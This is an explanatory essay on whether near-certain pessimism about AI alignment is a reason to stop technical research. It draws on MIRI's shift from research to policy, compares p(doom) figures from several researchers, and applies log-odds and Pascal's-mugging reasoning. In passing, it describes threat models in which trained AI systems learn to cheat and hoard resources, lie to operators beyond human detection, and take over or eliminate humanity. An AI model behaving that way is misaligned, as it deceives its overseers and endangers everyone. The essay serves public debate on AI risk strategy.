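# Whether Near-Certain Pessimism About AI Alignment Is a Reason to Abandon Technical Research

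## What do near-certain pessimists claim, and what choices does the claim leave open?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers, or humanity at large, intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people who made them. Some of this work is practical, like training current models to behave well, looking inside them for unintended aims, and testing them for cheating. Other work is closer to philosophy and mathematics, such as studying what it means for a machine to have a goal. Researchers worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at essentially every mental task. It does not exist yet, but the leading AI companies say openly that they are trying to build it.

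A small group of researchers thinks that humanity will almost certainly fail to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives if development stays on its present course. The best-known of these near-certain pessimists work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, after Soares had spent about a decade on the technical problem. Whether their view makes further technical research pointless depends on exactly what they are near certain of, and their public statements mix several different claims.

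### Why some researchers expect failure

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea. He holds that intelligence is not a single quantity running from animals through dull and clever humans up to machines, and that any intelligent mechanism solves some problems well and others badly. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026) that "big" can mean tall, wide or heavy, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 is better than its GPT-2 in every way, and that nobody has a good argument for why progress should level off just below human ability.

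Alexander's reply takes the argument only as far as very capable machines. Soares's reasons for thinking them dangerous begin with how companies make them, as he explained in a podcast conversation, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). Engineers gather computing power and data, and they understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model, but not the resulting numbers. Soares compared this to breeding animals, where a breeder can know all about the pens and very little about the DNA. He told the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) that models learn tendencies and do not follow instructions. Training on hundreds of millions of hard problems instils whatever tendencies help to solve them, which can include hoarding resources and cheating. A far more capable system with these tendencies could get rid of people without hating them, simply because it was competing with them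 for the same resources.

Engineers usually fix bad designs after they fail. Soares thinks superintelligence rules this out. He argues that today's models are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. If a more capable system tried and succeeded, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so an alignment method has to work on the first try. But researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to succeed. A method that relies on people noticing lies or understanding plans may work well on those systems, then fail on one that lies better than people can detect. Test results carry over only if nothing important changes between the weak systems and the strong ones, and pessimists expect a great deal to change.

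Less pessimistic writers think alignment may still be achievable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, describes the route Alexander has in mind as stringing together improvements to present techniques until AI systems can take over alignment research, and hoping that each aligned generation helps align the next. Mowshowitz thinks this could work, but he also finds the pessimists' reply reasonable. They argue that alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first try, and that AI systems doing the research will miss key parts of it.

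### Four probabilities

People tend to compress this whole dispute into one number, p(doom): a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A post on the term, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, recommends at least separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. How hard superintelligence is to handle, and how competently humanity will go about it, are different questions. For a decision about research it helps to split the number further, into four:

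- the dated risk: the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by a given date, by whatever route;
- the conditional risk: the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence with present methods;
- the chance of a solution: the probability that researchers solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence;
- the chance of a halt: the probability that an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI comes first.

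Suppose, for illustration, that a person sees a 20% chance of a halt in the next ten years. Without a halt, they see a 75% chance that some company builds superintelligence in that time. If one does, they see a 5% chance that researchers have solved alignment by then. If alignment is unsolved, they see a 95% chance of catastrophe.

| How the ten years go | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
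| A halt | 0.20 | 20% |
| No halt, but no superintelligence yet | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |
| Superintelligence, with alignment solved | 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.05 | 3% |
| Superintelligence with present methods; humanity survives | 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 3% |
| Superintelligence with present methods; catastrophe | 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 54% |

This person puts the conditional risk at 95% and the dated risk at 54%, and these estimates are consistent. Most of the gap comes from the chance of a halt and the chance that superintelligence takes longer than ten years. New information about either can change the dated risk while the conditional risk stays at 95%. If the person raises the chance of a halt from 20% to 60%, the dated risk drops to 27%. If the chance of a halt stays at 20% but the chance of superintelligence within the decade rises from 75% to 90%, the dated risk rises to 65%, although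 the person has learned nothing new about alignment.

In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published a report on how far AI was speeding up AI research, and many forecasters shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario is now an intelligence explosion in 2027, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thought that people had updated too much. Whether or not he was right, an estimate of the risk by a given date made in 2025 is hard to compare with one made in late 2026, even when both come from the same person.

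The table simplifies in at least two ways. It assumes that solving alignment ends the danger, whereas Mowshowitz thinks humanity could align its AI systems and still lose, because the current plans for what to do with them are bad. It also covers only ten years. Over a period long enough that superintelligence is sure to arrive unless a halt prevents it, the same beliefs imply a risk of about 72%.

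### The figures people have given

Asked in October 2026 whether humans might be gone in ten years, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", as quoted in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Fortune also reported the odds as better than even in Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Mint reports that in the same interview Soares said of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable."

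Soares's conditional figure is higher, though his own wording is less certain. In a 2025 interview with The Times, he put extinction at "at least 95%" if humanity stays on its current course, according to a Russian-language report in the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az, *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%* ("AI will destroy humanity with a probability of 95%"). In his September 2026 essay, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he writes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". He had also said "most likely outcome" when the political scientist Yascha Mounk asked him what the book's title meant. Taken literally, that phrase fits a probability of 60% as well as one of 95%. Soares has also pointed out that the title begins with "if". He suggested to Exame that it be read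 like a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over that cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but common sense says to stop it before debating the exact odds.

His figures are consistent with each other. A conditional risk of 95% and a dated risk just above 50% imply a probability of at least 53% that someone builds superintelligence with present methods within ten years (0.50 ÷ 0.95), assuming that catastrophe comes no other way. That leaves up to 47% for a halt, slower progress or better methods. The timing is also the least certain part of his forecast. In the 2025 conversation with Bateman, he said it was very hard to predict and could be that same year or ten years off, though probably less than twenty.

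Yudkowsky's estimate is harder to establish. In a passage that Currier (2025) reposts, a New York Times reporter wrote in September 2025 that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI was going to kill him. The figure comes from the reporter's memory of a conversation and has no deadline or condition. Lists of p(doom) figures usually put Yudkowsky above 95%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) notes that he "rejects a polite percentage", and ties the claim in the book's title to superhuman AI that companies build with present methods. His firmest public position is therefore that disaster is nearly certain if companies build such AI.

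Roman Yampolskiy, a Latvian computer scientist and former research adviser to MIRI, has the highest estimates in circulation. The same lists give his estimate only as a range, from 99.9% to 99.999999%. That range is much wider than it looks, because humanity has one chance in a thousand at the low end and one in a hundred million at the high end.

Others who take the danger seriously give far lower estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was speaking for himself, that he rated the risk from current models as low, and that he saw no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The press often attributes an estimate of 10% to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, but his own words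 were more tentative. When the BBC put Hubinger's claim to him, he replied that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Alexander puts his "unconditional p(doom)" at 25%. The word "unconditional" matters because he also gives a better than 90% chance of success to a very well executed plan for getting through without a global pause. He reasons that such a plan would make for a much better world than the one he expects, so its risk should be a little less than half of his overall 25%. A pessimist about present methods disagrees with him mainly about how far good execution can lower the conditional risk.

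Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to putting numbers on the risk at all. He writes that people who hear "10%" from the head of a research team assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a track record of predicting one. His objection seems right about precision, and it applies more to Yampolskiy's 99.999999% than to Hubinger's "greater than 10%". Hinton concedes that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. He still thinks it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, since ignorance is no reason to settle on a small number. Ranges are a fair compromise, and the post on p(doom) recommends them for most people.

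### Four responses

Someone who thinks the chance of a solution is tiny can respond in four ways. One is to stop technical alignment research, because it will not succeed in time or because it does harm. Another is to bet on long shots, projects with a small chance of solving much of the problem. A third is to develop a foundational theory of agents, goals and concepts that does not depend on today's AI systems and may be useful later. The last is to gain time by delaying superintelligence through policy, public persuasion, standards, and agreements between companies or states.

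"Stop" here refers to alignment research, not to the building of AI, and a person can favor stopping one without the other. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira interviewed Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard. Casper supports a pause in AI development and would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He is relatively unworried about extinction but fears that a handful of companies will wield extremely powerful AI over an enfeebled public. So a person can want alignment research to stop without being a pessimist about alignment.

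Soares now mainly advocates buying time. He wants the United States and China to track advanced AI chips the way states track fissile material, and he wants to halt the training of general-purpose systems while allowing narrower work on cancer or self-driving cars. Alexander wants people to work for a global pause and prepare in case it fails. People can combine responses. Someone with the beliefs in the table above, who gives a halt a 20% chance and a solution a 5% chance, might spend most of the week on policy and the rest on theory, because a halt would give the theory time to mature.

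## What have the most pessimistic researchers done so far?

MIRI's founders started out as optimists. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. He dropped that assumption once he looked into the problem, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts this in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which he published in January 2024 to announce that technical research would no longer be MIRI's main work. He writes as an insider justifying a decision, but he is frank about what had gone wrong.

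### Two research programmes, 2013–2020

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into building communities of people who cared about existential risk and reasoning well. In 2013 it turned to foundational research, which it called agent foundations. One question in this research was how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. MIRI also tried to help the young alignment field outside the institute start well.

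In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions that needed much more engineering. Its yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest. It also began keeping its research private by default, for fear that safety research might also make AI systems more powerful.

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Outsiders can hardly check this, because so much of the work stayed private. But the verdict deserves some weight, since both men had good reason to want their own programme to succeed. Soares had not given up on technical research altogether, as he said they were still searching for plans that "may yet have a shot at working".

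He had doubted humanity's prospects for longer than that. In an October 2026 interview covered by Mint, he said he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade because he was unsure that humanity had a long-term future. He would have made that decision around 2016, when MIRI was still mainly a research institute and had not yet begun the programme that failed.

### Looking for another plan, 2021–2022

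MIRI scaled back its alignment research from late 2020, and its spending fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022. According to Bourgon's update, MIRI spent these years searching for better plans, arguing with other researchers and writing up its background views. It kept supporting both research programmes on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, but MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other groups working on AI risk, including Redwood Research, and often advised engineers and researchers to apply there.

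MIRI still made some large bets. An employee later recalled that in 2020–21 many people worked on an ambitious project based on a speculative idea. It came to essentially nothing, but the employee called it the right bet.

Meanwhile, the institute's public statements became more pessimistic. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and that people could only hope for a miracle and prepare for it. His April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" discussed how to act when the odds are that bad. Bourgon's explanation is that aligning smarter-than-human systems required vastly more technical understanding than anyone had. He thought most of the field was working on questions other than the core difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away, and that MIRI had also made too little progress.

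MIRI did not turn to politics in these years, though. According to Bourgon, the obstacles to an international agreement looked so obvious that until recently MIRI had much more hope for a technical route, despite the lack of progress on it. Its leaders were already very pessimistic about alignment roughly two years before they changed strategy, so their pessimism alone did not cause the change.

### The turn to policy, 2023–2024

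Bourgon says two things changed in 2023: MIRI's hope in a timely technical solution fell further, and its hope in public persuasion rose.

Some MIRI staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than expected, and concluded that someone might build a world-destroying system with few or no new algorithmic ideas. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people in all areas, would arrive. The median estimate was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, raised partly by one researcher's estimate of 52.

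Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and his March article for TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Many people with no background in AI reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading machine-learning researcher, warned publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon spoke at a US Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

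This is good evidence that people were willing to listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would stop anything. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but MIRI chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

Bourgon set out three objectives. The first was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not go that far, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. The second was communication, mostly in support of the first. Research came last, and he doubted that alignment research would succeed in time unless policy gave it more time. In a footnote he added that Soares and Yudkowsky would rather leave alignment to people with enhanced intelligence.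 MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same reasons and described the halt it wanted as one "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward".

Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the announcement's central choice, and he included her objection in a footnote. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but she thought research was what it did best over the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial research programme and hire more people for empirical work.

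The research she described was mostly meant to support regulation, for example by working out safety standards and ways to measure whether a system meets them. She also wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks. She thought the debate lacked technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, that would persuade government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. MIRI, by contrast, was planning to address the public with philosophical arguments. She expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

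Thiergart mainly disagreed about whom MIRI should try to convince, and with what. Nothing in her note depends on researchers solving alignment in time. MIRI did part of what she wanted by forming a technical governance team, which commented on draft US guidance for managing AI risks and took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI.

One reader who replied to the announcement raised a more basic objection, that past failures to solve alignment were weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever formed their own line of attack, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists had similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. Another reader worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research then made progress, or only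 seemed to. Someone at MIRI replied that they were not nervous about relying on the premise that a solution would come too late, but that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

### The foundations team leaves

At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they came to doubt that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided to separate completely.

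Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" it. The process leading to that decision took up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and after that he was applying for grants and jobs. More than a month after losing his job he had no funding, so he set up a page where readers could pay for his work directly. In his case, at least, the break took time away from his research both before and after it happened.

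An outside commenter asked why MIRI, which wanted a halt, would stop hosting the research that a halt was supposed to allow time for. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good that the team existed. The staff member added that MIRI was still sponsoring some other alignment research and would probably sponsor more.

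### The book and the money

MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring and training people for its new work. It set out its position in *The Problem*, which it posted on its website before Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) republished it that August. Like Soares, they expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and the only remedy among their key points is "a sufficiently aggressive policy response".

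Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress, and offered 1,000 free copies to mark its first anniversary. MIRI says that members of Congress have told it the book influenced their thinking. Such reports are a weak measure of success, as MIRI more or less conceded when it said it was too early to judge the book's effect.

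In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, not knowing whether the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for a campaign against superintelligence. It raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 people gave. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the donations, so many of its earlier supporters were still willing to fund it.

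Two larger gifts followed in early 2026: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. This brings the total to about $16 million, more than twice the $7.1 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2025. It projected that it would spend around $8 million in 2026. As a campaigning organisation, MIRI now costs about as much to run as it did at the height of its research programme.

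MIRI spends the money on a different kind of staff. The communications team had about seven full-time members at the end of 2025, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. When MIRI advertised for more, it described a sample team meeting in which one person reports on a collaboration with a well-known YouTuber and a pitch to Netflix, and another has tried half a dozen metaphors to find the one that best clears up a common confusion about AI. *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025) introduced new colleagues, including a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council.

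By the summer of 2026 MIRI had started AI StopWatch, a daily news service. It also covers jobs, robots and privacy, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more open to its view of the long-term risks. Soares and Bourgon gave talks and interviews, and MIRI argued in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that the United States should take the lead in arranging a global halt.

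MIRI's technical governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. An earlier paper by the team compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is about to surpass people, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The team also announced a 2026 research fellowship for roughly five to twenty people, according to a discussion of *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI*. This work is technical, but it is about how to monitor chips and verify agreements, and none of it would make an AI system pursue what people intend.

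### How much alignment research is left at MIRI?

In December 2025, MIRI described its remaining alignment work as "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Gretta Duleba, who managed its communications team for about a year and a half, says MIRI never stopped doing alignment research, though it is now a much smaller part of what MIRI does. She says the research continued because nobody at MIRI wants to halt AI forever, so somebody will eventually have to find a technical solution. When a reader asked how many full-time alignment researchers MIRI had when she left, she said that was not for her to answer.

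It is unclear from MIRI's publications how much technical research it still does. In late 2026 the six most recent posts on its website were all about policy or communications, judging by their summaries. But MIRI long kept its research private by default, so it could be doing more than it publishes. The remaining effort is probably small, since MIRI itself uses that word and Duleba, who wanted to correct the impression that the work had ended, agreed that it had shrunk.

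Duleba's own career went the other way. After helping Yudkowsky write, edit and launch the book, she had too little to do. She left MIRI on good terms early in 2026, and since 1 January she has worked full time on alignment. She is studying with John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on natural abstractions, roughly the idea that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same basic concepts from looking at the same world. If that is true, it might be possible to find human concepts inside an AI system and direct the system toward them. So far she has done more studying than original research, partly because Wentworth has never written down much of what he knows, and she plans to write it up for others. When she explained her move, she was waiting to hear about a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also supported MIRI's fundraiser.

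She explained the move in personal terms, describing herself as a technical person who was always better suited to mathematical problems than to public communication. She did not say that she had become more hopeful about solving alignment in time.

The table lists these choices. It covers only a small group of people who all worked at MIRI, so it is weak evidence of how pessimists elsewhere have spent their time.

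| Person or body | Stated view | Main activity before | Main activity since |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Extinction is the expected outcome of superintelligence built with present methods | Foundational research from 2013; engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020 | Policy and communications from 2023, with a small amount of alignment research |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Disaster is nearly certain if companies build superintelligence with present methods | Alignment research at MIRI | The book, interviews and advocacy of a halt |
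| Nate Soares | At least 95% risk on the present course; above 50% within ten years | Alignment research at MIRI | The book, talks, interviews and meetings with policymakers |
| Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and the agent foundations team | Demski counts the research among "the most important things"; MIRI's leaders doubted it would pay off in time | Foundational research at MIRI | Independent research after June 2024; Demski was still seeking funding that summer |
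| Gretta Duleba | A halt cannot last forever, so a technical solution is still necessary | Managing MIRI's communications; work on the book | Full-time alignment research from January 2026 |

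## Is research worth doing when success is very unlikely?

Duleba went back to alignment research without saying that she expected it to succeed. Her choice makes sense if the research can still change the odds. The marginal value of a year of work depends on how much it changes the probability of success. If a newcomer can raise a problem's chance of being solved from 5% to 6%, that is a better use of the year than working on a problem that other people will almost certainly solve, where the newcomer can add little.

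The probability of success still matters indirectly, because most efforts raise it very little when it is very low. Pessimists have a standard explanation for this.

### The success curve

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, or *p* / (1 − *p*). A 50% chance means odds of 1:1, a 5% chance means 1:19, and a 0.1% chance means 1:999. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Plotting probability against log odds gives the S-shaped logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

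People who use this curve assume that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. This is plausible when success requires many things to go right. If a plan needs five unlikely steps to work, making one of them twice as likely roughly doubles a small overall chance. It is less plausible when a single insight might solve the problem.

Doubling the odds takes a probability from *p* to 2*p* / (1 + *p*), a gain of *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*).

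| Chance of success | Odds | Log odds (bits) | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 15% | 3:17 | −2.5 | 26.1% | 11.1 |
| 5% | 1:19 | −4.2 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 1:99 | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 0.000001% | 1:100 million | −26.6 | 0.000002% | 0.000001 |

Progress that doubles the odds of success raises the chance of success about 167 times less when that chance is 0.1% than when it is 50%. But the gains grow as doublings accumulate. Ten doublings raise a 0.1% chance to just over 50%, and the last adds about 17 percentage points. A project that looks almost worthless alone could therefore matter a good deal if nine others like it succeed. Someone who estimates 0.1% has presumably already allowed for the projects they expect, so only better news than expected would raise their estimate.

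Yudkowsky used the logistic success curve in 2017 to argue for giving up on a project with almost no chance of success. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a dialogue in which Amber asks a security expert, Coral, to help a drone company she has invested in, whose head sees no need to plan for security yet. Amber argues that raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that if the odds against the project are a million to one, some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. Coral says it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80% if a project already had a 15% chance.

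Coral's advice to give up on projects that nobody can salvage makes sense partly because somebody else could start a better drone company, although Coral doubts that Amber could pick the right person to run it. Humanity has no comparable alternative in AI alignment.

### Yudkowsky's proposal to count in bits

In April 2022 Yudkowsky applied the same curve to humanity's survival and reached a different conclusion. He wrote that it is hard to keep going when doubling the chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people stop pinning their hopes on survival and try to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, however bad the odds are.

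*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes the proposal as a change of goal, from securing survival to raising its log odds. People who care about survival but think they can do nothing likely to secure it often do nothing. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, but a false belief distorts other beliefs that depend on it. Raising the log odds requires no such belief, because a person can make progress on it in any situation. The post concedes that the new goal may lead to different actions than the old one, but suggests that this does less damage than false hope.

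Yudkowsky's main example was Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought that, at best, this work would let someone at an AI company give a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators, and the managers would find reasons to carry on. He still valued it, because without Olah there would probably be no attempt at a warning. He defended MIRI's failed research in a similar way, arguing that nobody could know the problem was too hard until somebody made a serious attempt. That is a good argument for a first attempt, but it is weaker for later attempts along the same lines.

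Yudkowsky posted this on 1 April under the title "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", and many readers were unsure what to make of it. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* reprints part of the post with a note from a writer who did not know how seriously to take it. A MIRI colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the post was sincere except for two jokes: the title, since MIRI had not adopted dignity as a strategy, and the closing exchange, in which an imaginary reader asks whether the whole post is an April Fool's joke and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" The "0%" was loose talk, not an estimate.

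The colleague also wanted to correct the idea that everyone at MIRI was so pessimistic. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers had put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers are weak evidence of what the whole staff believed. If the remainder is the chance of success, doubling the odds of success would raise that chance by 16 or 17 percentage points on the three least pessimistic estimates, and by only about 4 and 2 points on the other two.

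Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed that people should maximise the log odds, but found talk of dying demotivating. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from card games that means working out which unlikely draws could still win a losing game and playing for those. Other readers replied that people facing superintelligence, unlike card players, cannot list their outs. Yudkowsky had warned against the similar mistake of assuming that one's favourite miracle will happen.

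One commenter gave a more practical reason to count dignity. Someone comparing two plans may estimate that the chance of success is still 0% under either, yet be able to tell that one is better. Scoring the plans at three and four units of dignity shows the difference. This works only if people's sense of which plan is more dignified tracks the odds better than their direct guesses do, and the commenter said the whole framing depends on this.

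Averaging gains and losses in bits undervalues risky plans when survival is unlikely. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a plan is equally likely to quadruple the odds or cut them to a quarter. The plan gains or loses two bits, so its average gain in bits is zero. But it leaves the chance of survival at either 0.4% or 0.025%, which averages to 0.21%, more than double the original figure. From even odds, the same gamble leads to 80% or 20%, and the average stays at 50%. It is therefore better to calculate the overall probability first and then convert it to bits.

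### Less effort, or different effort?

Bits of log-odds are useful for ranking plans but are a poor guide to how hard to work, because gaining one bit raises the probability of survival far less at 0.1% than at 50%. In the same post, Yudkowsky treated effort as a separate question. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed to be somewhere around 50%, and had burned himself out to some degree. Now that he put the odds much lower, he was taking some time off and trying "a little less hard". This fits the curve, since work on survival loses value compared with rest, family or any good deed whose benefits arrive soon as the odds worsen.

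It recommends this for research and politics alike. Suppose a year's work on one option multiplies humanity's odds of success by 1.5, and a year on another multiplies them by 1.2. (Real people achieve far less.) If the chance of success starts at 50%, the first option adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 4.5. If it starts at 0.1%, they add about 0.05 and 0.02 points. The first option adds more than twice as much in both cases, so becoming more pessimistic overall is a reason to do less of both, but not to switch from one to the other.

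Switching from research to another strategy requires evidence that the other strategy would improve the odds more. MIRI thought it had such evidence in 2023, when it became more hopeful about public persuasion and less hopeful about research. If it had become more pessimistic about both, that alone would have given it no reason to prefer political work to research.

Alignment and a halt may also have different chances of success. Someone who gives alignment a 5% chance and a halt a 20% chance gains more from doubling the chance of a halt, if both doublings are equally hard. They may not be, and the comparison also depends on how much a halt is worth if no alignment solution follows it.

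Low odds have not always discouraged pessimists from working on alignment. According to a colleague, Soares gave humanity only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI in 2014, before he ran MIRI. The colleague said his estimate rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and then came back down. Doubling the odds of success raises a 5% chance to about 9.5% and a 50% chance to about 67%. The gain from 5% is more than a quarter of the gain from 50%, so he had a good reason to work on the problem even at his lower estimate.

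### When is a chance too small to act on?

All of this assumes that a small chance of a huge benefit is worth its probability times its size. Many philosophers think this reasoning fails when the probability is small enough, and the standard example is Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes the original version, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The victim is almost sure the mugger is lying, but if the mugger names a large enough number, even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to justify paying. Yudkowsky invented the case, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a fictional dialogue.

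In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues that what matters is the chance that one's own action makes the difference. He is responding to people who worry about AI, who often say that a high p(doom) distinguishes their case from a Pascal's mugging. Thornley asks readers to imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for a wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but nobody should hand over their wallet, because the stranger almost certainly cannot affect the coin.

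Thornley argues that this chance is high enough for AI, since most people are only about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. The argument is loose because he sets the threshold at "1 in a bajillion", which almost any real chance would exceed.

Suppose a thousand researchers together double humanity's odds of survival. If the chance of survival was 5% without them, each researcher adds, on average, about a 1 in 22,000 chance. If it was 0.1%, each adds about 1 in a million. A pessimist about the research itself would say that a thousand people might improve the odds by only 1%, and then each adds about 1 in 2 million, even from a starting chance of 5%.

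People regularly act on chances like these. One estimate in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance that a single vote decides an election at between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. In an electorate of ten million, that is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, yet few people think that voting for the public good is a case of Pascal's mugging. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as Pascalian. That threshold applies to the danger itself, though, and Thornley's story shows why a large danger is not enough to justify acting.

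A reader of Thornley's post added that small contributions can add up. If thousands of people could together make a catastrophe much less likely, but each followed a rule of ignoring their tiny share, they would bring the catastrophe on. This argument helps only when the combined effect is substantial, a condition Yudkowsky had already made explicit in *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*. He argued that each dollar added to a large effort always has a tiny chance of being decisive, and that this is harmless. The Pascal's Wager objection would apply only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and people used the size of the prize to end the discussion.

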